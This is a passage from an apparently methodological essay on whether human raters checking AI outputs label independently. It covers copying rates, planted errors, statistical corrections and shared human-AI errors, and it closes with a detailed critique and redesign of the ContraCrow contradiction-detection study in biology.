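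Finally, researchers who plant errors need to be sure that the AI's verdicts are wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI whose verdicts matched a public dataset's labels on 70% of them. By those labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Three doctors then graded the same X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's verdicts. They found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call, and on the other 27 the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant (78.4% to 80.8%). Whether the students appeared to rely too much on the AI's positive or negative verdicts depended on how the researchers treated the ambiguous X-rays. The doctors disagreed a good deal with each other, so their grades weren't necessarily better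 than the dataset's. Researchers should plant errors in items that experts find clear.

Suppose 10% of the planted errors are actually correct verdicts. The estimate of c is still 30%, because the mistake affects both groups in the same way. But the share of AI errors that raters appear to catch falls from 59.5% to 54.6%, because the study counts some correct labels as misses.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

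A project with an unaided subset can use it to correct AI labels for the whole dataset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the standard method. To estimate an average, such as the share of claims that are supported, a researcher counts each "supported" label as 1 and every other label as 0, then calculates:

Estimate = average AI label in the large set − average of (AI label − human label) in the small set

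Suppose an automatic judge marks 80% of 10,000 claims as supported, but only 65% are. People label a random 200 of these claims and find that the judge's figure is 15 points too high. Subtracting 15 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

The method requires no assumptions about the AI judge's accuracy, and it gives a narrower margin of error than the human labels alone if the judge is reasonably accurate. If the judge's only mistakes are to accept unsupported claims, the margin here is about 5 points either way, compared with 6.6 for the 200 human labels alone.

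But the method relies on the human labels being correct. A copied label always matches the AI's, so it hides any error the AI made. If raters copy a share c of the labels, the correction is multiplied by 1 − c. With a copying rate of 40%, the 15-point correction becomes 9 points, and the estimate falls only to 71%. Copying also makes the differences between human and AI labels less variable, which narrows the margin of error to about 4 points. The study would report a range from 67% to 75%, which looks more precise but excludes the true value. Labelling more claims would narrow the range further around the wrong value.

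Relying less on the AI labels doesn't help. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method with an adjustable weight on the AI labels. Whatever the weight, the AI terms cancel out on average and leave the average human label, which is 71% in this example. In a simulation in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), existing correction methods didn't improve as the AI became more accurate, because the human labels contained errors.

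Researchers who know the copying rate, c, can divide the correction by 1 − c, which turns 9 points back into 15. But if they estimated c from 100 planted errors, the uncertainty in c alone would leave the final estimate anywhere from about 61% to 68%.

Unaided raters make mistakes too, and there is a way to allow for these. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for a model's accuracy when raters are imperfect:

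Model's accuracy = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here r is the share of the model's answers that raters approve, s is the share of right answers they approve, and f is the share of wrong answers they approve. For the unaided raters in the first table, r = 0.64, s = 0.85 and f = 0.15. The formula gives 0.49 / 0.70 = 70%, which is correct.

If the raters copy 30% of their labels but the researchers use error rates measured when the raters were unaided, the formula gives (0.748 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 85%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected 74.8%. If the researchers instead measure the error rates under normal working conditions, they find s = 0.895 and f = 0.405, and the formula gives 70% again. A study can therefore recover the AI's accuracy from partly copied labels if it has enough test items with known answers, including both right and wrong AI verdicts, but it needs about 1.7 times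 as many labels to match the precision of independent ones. Choi and colleagues note that a single label per item generally can't establish the model's accuracy if nobody has measured the raters' reliability.

### Shared errors without copying

In the experiment on praise, the unaided tutors were wrong about 52% of the time on items the AI got wrong, but only about 25% of the time on the rest. Three of the four AI errors in each set were of the same type, so part of this gap may exist because one kind of message is hard for everyone to judge.

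*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which ten small and mid-sized language models answered 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had already answered. Each question had three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would pick the students' most common mistake a third of the time. When the models answered by letter and got a question wrong, they picked that mistake 49% to 59% of the time. When the researchers scored the text of each option separately, the figure was 39% to 44%. The overlap was above chance for every model, though its size depended partly on the format.

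*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports similar evidence for everyday reasoning. Changing one word in a problem about cause and effect could make both people and models more or less accurate. The paper also considers whether some of the supposedly human answers came from language models, which would produce the same pattern. Any study of shared errors now has to rule this out, which is easier with answers collected before 2022.

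One explanation is that models learn from text that people wrote. *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 paper on doctors and AI, suggests that a model trained on medical writing may pick up the same mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. The paper also warns against inferring too much from broad similarities. Doctors and models can both fixate on a first impression, but with different patients, so researchers have to compare their errors on the same cases.

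Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two parties accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

Both accept a false claim = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

Suppose an AI accepts 30% of false claims and a rater accepts 15%. If their errors are uncorrelated, they both accept the same 4.5% of false claims, and the rater catches 85% of the AI's errors. If the correlation is 0.3, they both accept the same 9.4%, and the rater catches only 69% of the AI's errors, although she hasn't copied anything.

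This won't show up as copying on planted-error items, because the formula for c subtracts the errors unaided raters make. A copying rate of zero shows that raters followed the rules, but they may still be a poor check on the AI. Researchers should also report unaided raters' error rates separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. If raters make many more errors on the items the AI got wrong, researchers may need raters with different expertise or evidence from a different source, such as the newspaper in the bridge example.

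Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true. For the bridge, these could be "The bridge opened before 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932 or later". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since that looks like a right answer. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

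The same test could work for a rater and an AI, although Gorbett and colleagues tried it only on models. The two claims should go in separate batches, because a rater who remembers the first claim will avoid contradicting herself. Contradictions shared with the AI would be clear evidence of a problem, but finding none wouldn't prove independence.

### Why agreement can't reveal the truth by itself

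Many labelling projects have no trusted answers and rely on latent-class methods, which estimate the right labels from patterns of agreement. The best known is the Dawid-Skene method (1979). It usually starts with the majority label for each item and estimates each rater's error rates against those labels. Then it gives more weight to raters who seem reliable, updates the labels, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

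This method works well when raters make unrelated mistakes. Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that it assumes errors are independent once you know the true label, so it does not allow for a shared source of error. Using it to test for independence would be circular.

A simple case shows how badly it can go wrong. Suppose both labels are equally common and everyone makes as many mistakes on one as on the other. Let d be twice a party's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If errors are independent, then for any two parties:

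2 × agreement − 1 = d₁ × d₂

With an AI and two raters, there are three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies. For the AI:

d² = (2 × agreement with rater 1 − 1)(2 × agreement with rater 2 − 1) / (2 × agreement between raters − 1)

With the unaided raters from the first table, this gives 0.28 × 0.28 / 0.49 = 0.16, so d is 0.4 and the AI's estimated accuracy is 70%, which is correct. With 30% copying, it gives 0.496 × 0.496 / 0.448 = 0.55, which raises the AI's estimated accuracy to 87%. The same calculation puts the raters at 83%. The AI would appear more accurate than the people checking it, because their labels all resemble the AI's. At 60% copying, the AI's estimated accuracy would be 97%.

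Models that judge together show what happens when errors are strongly related. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to judging whether a passage supports a claim. To measure how much independent information a panel provides, Kohli used a standard formula from survey research:

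Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The panel had k = 9 judges, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%, but it did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

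*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. That supports using people, but the comparison favours them because the "right" answer was the majority label from 100 people. A mistake that most people make wouldn't count as an error.

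Egami and Shin propose a less restrictive method, which allows for shared errors if researchers can measure their causes, such as a text's difficulty. With more than three sets of labels, researchers can also run a statistical test of the remaining assumption. The method could help when a confusing passage misleads every rater. It probably wouldn't help with copying, because no feature of the passage shows whether a rater opened a chatbot. Egami and Shin say researchers can either obtain trusted labels for some items or make assumptions about the errors. For a study of independence, a small set of trusted labels is the better choice.

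### What to report

Published studies often leave out the details needed to judge whether labels were independent. *HumanVQA* reviews 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text. Only 49 include a human baseline, and only one of those gives a time limit for participants. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5% of articles had no measure of agreement or coding protocol.

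*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, asks developers to give the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. These are sensible minimums for a rating study, but they are not enough to judge independence.

| What to report | What it lets a reader check |
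|---|---|
| Number of raters, qualifications, recruitment, pay and screening, including how many people failed | Whether the raters could do the task, and whether screening selected people who think like the researchers |
| The exact question, instructions and label options | Whether a label means support, truth or sound reasoning |
| The evidence raters saw and who or what selected it | Whether the AI influenced the labels through the evidence |
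| Any AI verdict, reasoning or critique on the screen, and when it appeared | Which labels came before contact with the AI |
| Permitted sources and tools, time limits, and the treatment of AI search summaries | Whether raters could have seen an AI answer without breaking a rule |
| Enforcement methods, known breaches and what happened to the affected labels | How seriously to take the ban |
| Agreement on first labels, and how the team settled disputes | Whether discussion produced the agreement |
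| Planted-error results for unaided and working raters, with the number of items and a margin of error | How much copying took place, and how much the study could have missed |
| Unaided accuracy on items the AI got right and items it got wrong | Whether people and the AI share errors without copying |
| Any statistical correction and its assumptions about human errors | Whether copied labels could have distorted the result |
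| Every rater's label for each item, without names | Whether other researchers get the same results |

A study with the numbers from the first example could put the main result in a few sentences:

> We tested for copying with 100 planted-error items. Raters in supervised sessions got 15% wrong, and raters working at home got 40.5% wrong. We estimate that raters at home copied an AI's verdict on 30% of items (95% interval: 17% to 43%). They caught about 60% of the AI's errors, so we report their labels as AI-assisted and score the AI only against labels from the supervised sessions.

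## Appraising a published protocol: contradictions in biology papers

Few published studies report enough detail for all of these checks. The 2024 paper by Skarlinski and colleagues comparing WikiCrow with Wikipedia reports more than most, including the full instructions to raters. It also tests a second FutureHouse system, ContraCrow, which looks for published findings that contradict a claim. ContraCrow ran on models from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the design of the test is still worth examining.

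In ContraCrow, one language model extracts a biology paper's claims, and another discards any it rates below 8 out of 10 for quality and generality. For each remaining claim, ContraCrow searches the literature, selects up to 15 passages, writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 5 means it found no evidence either way, and 8 or more counts as a contradiction. In one case, a 2010 paper linked the protein LEF1 to longer survival in colorectal cancer, and ContraCrow found a 2011 study that linked it to shorter survival.

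ContraCrow examined 3,180 claims from 93 papers in FutureHouse's database and flagged about 218 of the claims (6.85%), or 2.34 per paper. The researchers then hired experts to judge whether the flags were right.

### The two tasks

In the "validation" task, experts read ContraCrow's reasoning and said whether they agreed with it and with the conclusion, but only their answers about the conclusion counted. The researchers worried that the reasoning might sway people, so they added a "detection" task that hid it.

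| | Validation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100, all flagged | 30, of which 20 were flagged and 10 had scores of 0 to 4 |
| Experts | Five, with one on each claim | Five, with at least two on each claim |
| Passages | Up to 10 that ContraCrow had cited | Up to 15 that ContraCrow had considered |
| ContraCrow's reasoning | Shown | Hidden |
| Result | Experts agreed with 70% of flags | Experts agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims and with ContraCrow on 60.4% |

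Detection was much harder work. Each passage could run to 7,000 characters, so 15 of them could come to about 17,500 words. Reading them would take about 49 minutes even at the fast pace that Gienapp and colleagues assumed. One task paid $12 per claim and the other, presumably detection, paid $20. At $20 a claim, an expert who read everything could earn less than $25 an hour, so experts had a strong incentive to skim. One expert who had also taken many of the group's other tests volunteered that this was the hardest.

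### The rules on AI and outside sources

In both tasks, experts had to decide from the supplied passages alone. They could look up unfamiliar terms anywhere, but the instructions told them not to read further into the papers the passages came from. The instructions also told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI tools to reach a conclusion, and not to paste claims or passages into these tools, but they could use AI to "define terms or clarify concepts".

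That exception is risky because a definition can contain the answer. ContraCrow flagged a 1985 paper's claim that a protein called GBP occurs only in the cytosol (the fluid inside a cell) of certain human cells. Later research found it in other parts of the cell too. An expert who asks a chatbot "What is GBP?" may learn this without pasting in the claim or breaking any other rule. The exception was also largely unnecessary, because the researchers supplied definitions and acronyms with every claim and could have added missing terms on request.

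Skarlinski and colleagues describe no way of enforcing these rules. In a separate test, where people answered questions about scientific papers, they say they couldn't enforce a request to avoid AI. In a later round of that test, several people scored above 90% on questions where the earlier average had been 66.3%. The researchers found that some of the questions had leaked from GitHub onto sites that Google indexed, so an ordinary search returned the answers. They threw out the affected results. They caught the problem only because they had earlier scores on the same questions, and the contradiction tasks had no such comparison.

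### What 70 out of 100 shows

With 70 agreements on 100 claims, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 60% to 78%, and even that is probably too narrow. Each expert judged 20 claims that nobody else saw, so one lenient or harsh expert could move the rate by several points without anyone being able to detect it.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.0001 for this result, which matches a test against 50% agreement. Experts who have just read a well-written argument for one side wouldn't be expected to agree half the time by chance, so a more useful baseline would be how often experts found contradictions in the same claims without the argument.

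The paper also reports a score of 0.82 on F1, the measure from the tagging experiment. That sounds better than 70% but contains no extra information. ContraCrow's list has 100 contradictions and the experts' list has 70, all of them also on ContraCrow's:

F1 = 2 × 70 / (100 + 70) = 0.82

ContraCrow couldn't lose points for missed contradictions, because the task included no unflagged claims. A system that flagged every claim in every paper would also score 0.82 if experts agreed with 70% of its flags.

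### Why the two tasks don't measure anchoring

The ten-point gap between 70% and 60.4% doesn't show how far the reasoning pulled experts towards ContraCrow, because the two figures measure different things. The 70% is the share of flagged claims that experts accepted, while the 60.4% also counts claims where ContraCrow and the expert both saw no contradiction. Someone who answered "yes, contradicted" to all 30 detection claims would have matched ContraCrow on 67% of them, more than the experts did.

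The comparable figure would be the share of the 20 flagged claims that experts accepted in the detection task. The paper doesn't report it, but the published numbers limit its range, assuming each expert saw roughly the same mix of claims. Agreement on 60.4% of 30 claims is about 18 claims. If experts agreed with ContraCrow on all ten unflagged claims, they accepted only about 8 of the 20 flagged ones, or 41%. To have accepted 70% of the flagged claims, they must have found contradictions in about six of the ten claims that ContraCrow rated as supported by the literature. That seems unlikely, so experts probably accepted noticeably fewer flags when they couldn't see the reasoning.

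This still doesn't show anchoring. The flagged part of the detection task has only 20 claims, and they weren't the same ones as in the validation task. Experts also had more to read in detection, so they may have missed real contradictions that the reasoning would have pointed out. They may also all have done detection first, since the validation instructions describe that task as "very similar" to the usual work and explain only what has changed.

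The answer options were also mismatched. A claim counted as contradicted only if ContraCrow rated it at least "contradiction" on its scale, so "possibly a contradiction" and "nuanced contradiction" did not count. Experts answered a yes-or-no question and were not told how to classify a nuanced contradiction. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what "contradiction" means.

Skarlinski and colleagues emphasise that experts agreed more with each other than with ContraCrow, and suggest that ContraCrow was overconfident. It may have been, but much of the 15-point gap in agreement could come from how they chose the claims. They selected them so that ContraCrow had answered "yes" to two-thirds. If experts answered "yes" to one-third and everyone answered at random in those proportions, experts would agree with each other 56% of the time and with ContraCrow 44% of the time. That would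 account for about 11 of the 15 points. The comparison between experts also rests on ten pairs drawn from the same five people. If only two experts judged each claim, the average pair had three claims in common.

### ContraCrow chose the passages

The experts still depended on ContraCrow even though its reasoning was hidden, because its search picked every passage they read. In the validation task, they saw only the passages it had cited in support of its conclusion. If it had found 15 passages and cited the four that contradicted the claim, the experts would not have seen the other 11, even if several supported the claim or explained the conflict.

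Apparent contradictions between papers often disappear with more context. Two studies of LEF1 could report opposite results because they used different patients or measured the protein differently. An expert who sees only one excerpt from each is unlikely to notice these differences. The labels can show that the passages conflict with the claim, but not whether a biologist who knew the field would say the two papers disagree.

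### Is 1.64 a lower bound?

The paper multiplies 2.34 flags per paper by 70% to get 1.64, and calls this a lower bound on the number of contradictions per biology paper that people could validate. There is some reason to call it a lower bound. On a benchmark of true and false statements made from questions about papers, ContraCrow was right 73% of the time and flagged 7% of the true statements, which implies that it flagged only about half of the false ones. If it also misses half of the contradictions in real papers, the true number could be well above 1.64.

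But a lower bound also has to hold if the errors are in the opposite direction. Sampling error in the two numbers alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.0. If experts would have accepted only 41% of flags without the reasoning, the figure drops to about 0.95.

Some validated contradictions may not be contradictions between papers. A language model wrote the claims, and the instructions warned experts that some might mix up gene names or be unsupported by their source paper. Experts could mark such claims as bad, but in the validation task they still had to evaluate them. If ContraCrow misread a paper and then found another paper that contradicted the misreading, an expert could correctly answer "yes". The instructions also said that several claims might come from the same passage and repeat each other, so one disagreement could count two or three times.

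The benchmark's false-alarm rate also raises doubts about the flags. If ContraCrow wrongly flagged 7% of claims in real papers, it would produce about 223 flags from 3,180 claims with no contradictions, and it produced about 218. Some of those flags may still be right, since the benchmark used a different kind of statement and some of its "false alarms" may have been real contradictions. ContraCrow also correctly reported a lack of evidence for 98% of 42 invented claims that nobody had studied. But the case for most of the flags being right depends heavily on the experts, who had read ContraCrow's argument.

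It would be safer to call 1.64 an estimate of how many flags per paper an expert accepts after reading the system's reasoning. FutureHouse's announcement of the work, *PaperQA2*, is even less careful and gives the raw 2.34 as the number of statements per paper that other papers contradict.

### Redesigning the study

A new version could use the same claims and much of the same software. Before anyone looks for contradictions, two people who haven't seen ContraCrow's scores should check that each paper makes the claim attributed to it, and merge duplicate claims. The researchers then draw a sample that includes flagged claims, claims ContraCrow rated as supported by the literature, and claims it scored from 5 to 7. The original detection task left out that middle group, where missed contradictions are most likely.

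*When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), which tests whether AI reviews of scientific papers catch conflicts between figures and text, has a good template for this step. It samples 100 of 1,445 reviews from groups fixed in advance, including 15 controls in which the review either mentioned the relevant part without criticizing it or didn't mention it. Two annotators get separately shuffled files without model names or the automatic grader's verdicts. A hidden key records the size of each group so the researchers can weight the results back to the full set. The scoring program produces no statistics until both files are complete, so nobody can see partial results.

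Weighting matters because ContraCrow left about 2,962 claims unflagged. If experts found contradictions in 5% of those, that would add 1.6 contradictions per paper and roughly double the total. A sample of 200 unflagged claims with 10 contradictions among them would still give a wide interval, from about 0.9 to 2.9 additional contradictions per paper, but the 2024 study has no estimate of this number.

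People should find some of the evidence. For a random third of the claims, a biologist who hasn't seen ContraCrow's output could search with an open question such as "Where in the cell is GBP found?" Experts would then read the passages the biologist found mixed with ContraCrow's, in the same format and in random order. Doing this for every claim would be better but expensive, and a third is enough to show roughly how often human searching changes the verdict.

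Each claim then goes to two experts, and one of them, chosen at random, sees ContraCrow's reasoning. Both read the same passages and answer the same question, with a rule about whether nuanced contradictions count. Every expert should work in both conditions so that a harsh expert affects both results equally. The batch without reasoning has to come first, or experts could apply ContraCrow's way of reasoning to it. Since practice may then improve their judgments in the second batch, a few experts should do both batches without the reasoning to measure that improvement.

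If experts accept 70% of flags when they see the reasoning and 60% when they don't, the reasoning may have helped or misled them. As with assisted and unaided labels, a specialist who hasn't seen the reasoning or the labels can settle which by judging the disputed claims and a random sample of the others. Including some items with planted errors would also help.

### How many claims it would take

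For two groups of unrelated claims, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates with and without the reasoning. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 70% and 60%:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 350

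| Acceptance with the reasoning | Acceptance without it | Flagged claims per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | About 90 |
| 70% | 60% | About 350 |
| 70% | 65% | About 1,370 |

With 100 claims per group, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 19 points. If the same claims appear in both conditions, getting 350 flagged claims would take about 150 papers, at 2.34 flags per paper. At the original pay of $12 for a claim with reasoning and $20 for one without, the experts would cost about $11,200, not including the unflagged claims, the human searches or the specialist.

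Using the same claims in both conditions can reduce the number needed, because two experts tend to find the same claims convincing. If the correlation between their answers is 0.4, about 210 claims would be enough, slightly fewer than the roughly 218 that ContraCrow originally flagged. But that correlation is a guess and the formula ignores differences between experts, so it would be sensible to plan for 350 claims and measure the correlation in a pilot.

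### What the same group did next

The group's later work fixes some of these flaws. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) report in *Announcing Kosmos* that in November 2025 FutureHouse handed its platform to Edison Scientific, a new commercial spinout. Kosmos is an AI system that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes reports on what it finds. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 102 statements from three of these reports as supported or refuted.

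The main improvement is that Kosmos didn't choose the evidence used to check most of the statements. The researchers withheld its code and the papers it had cited from the experts, who reran the analysis with their own code or searched the literature themselves. The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate, with an interval of about 71% to 86%. The published percentages imply that 47 of 55 statements about data were accurate, as were 23 of 28 about the literature and 11 of 19 that interpreted the results.

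Experts still read Kosmos's report before judging its statements, so they knew its whole argument. To judge interpretations, they had to rely on context from the report and assume it was correct. Kosmos had asserted every statement and there were no controls, so an expert inclined to say "supported" would have raised the score without anyone noticing. If an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite answer. That is reasonable if they also keep the first label, but it lets a system's developers talk to the people grading it. The example instructions require experts to use Python but have no rule about AI tools. By late 2025, an expert asked to check a claim against the literature could easily have delegated this to an AI research assistant.

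*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks. One group of questions draws on 100 systematic reviews, in which experts gathered studies on a medical question and explained why they excluded some of them. The AI has to work out why a study was excluded. The reviewers found the studies and wrote their reasons for another purpose, so the model neither chose the evidence nor influenced the expected answer. But every question tells the AI that the reviewers rejected the study, so these questions can't show whether an AI would also find fault with good studies.

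| Weakness in the validation task | Mitchener and colleagues | Source-quality questions from Laurent and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The system chose the evidence | Fixed, except for interpretations | Fixed |
| Raters read the system's argument | Partly fixed: they read the report but not its code or sources | Fixed |
| No unflagged items or other controls | Not fixed | Not fixed: every study is one that reviewers excluded |
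| AI allowed for definitions | No AI rule in the example instructions | Doesn't apply, since the reviewers had already written the answers |

Neither study randomly showed or hid a system's reasoning on the same items, so the group's question about whether that reasoning sways experts is still open. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page lists LABBench2 and BixBench3, a test of computational biology, and neither has a task for detecting contradictions. For the literature questions, LABBench2's question writers had to make sure that no other source contradicted their answers. This requirement makes grading easier, but it excludes the kind of case ContraCrow was built to find.
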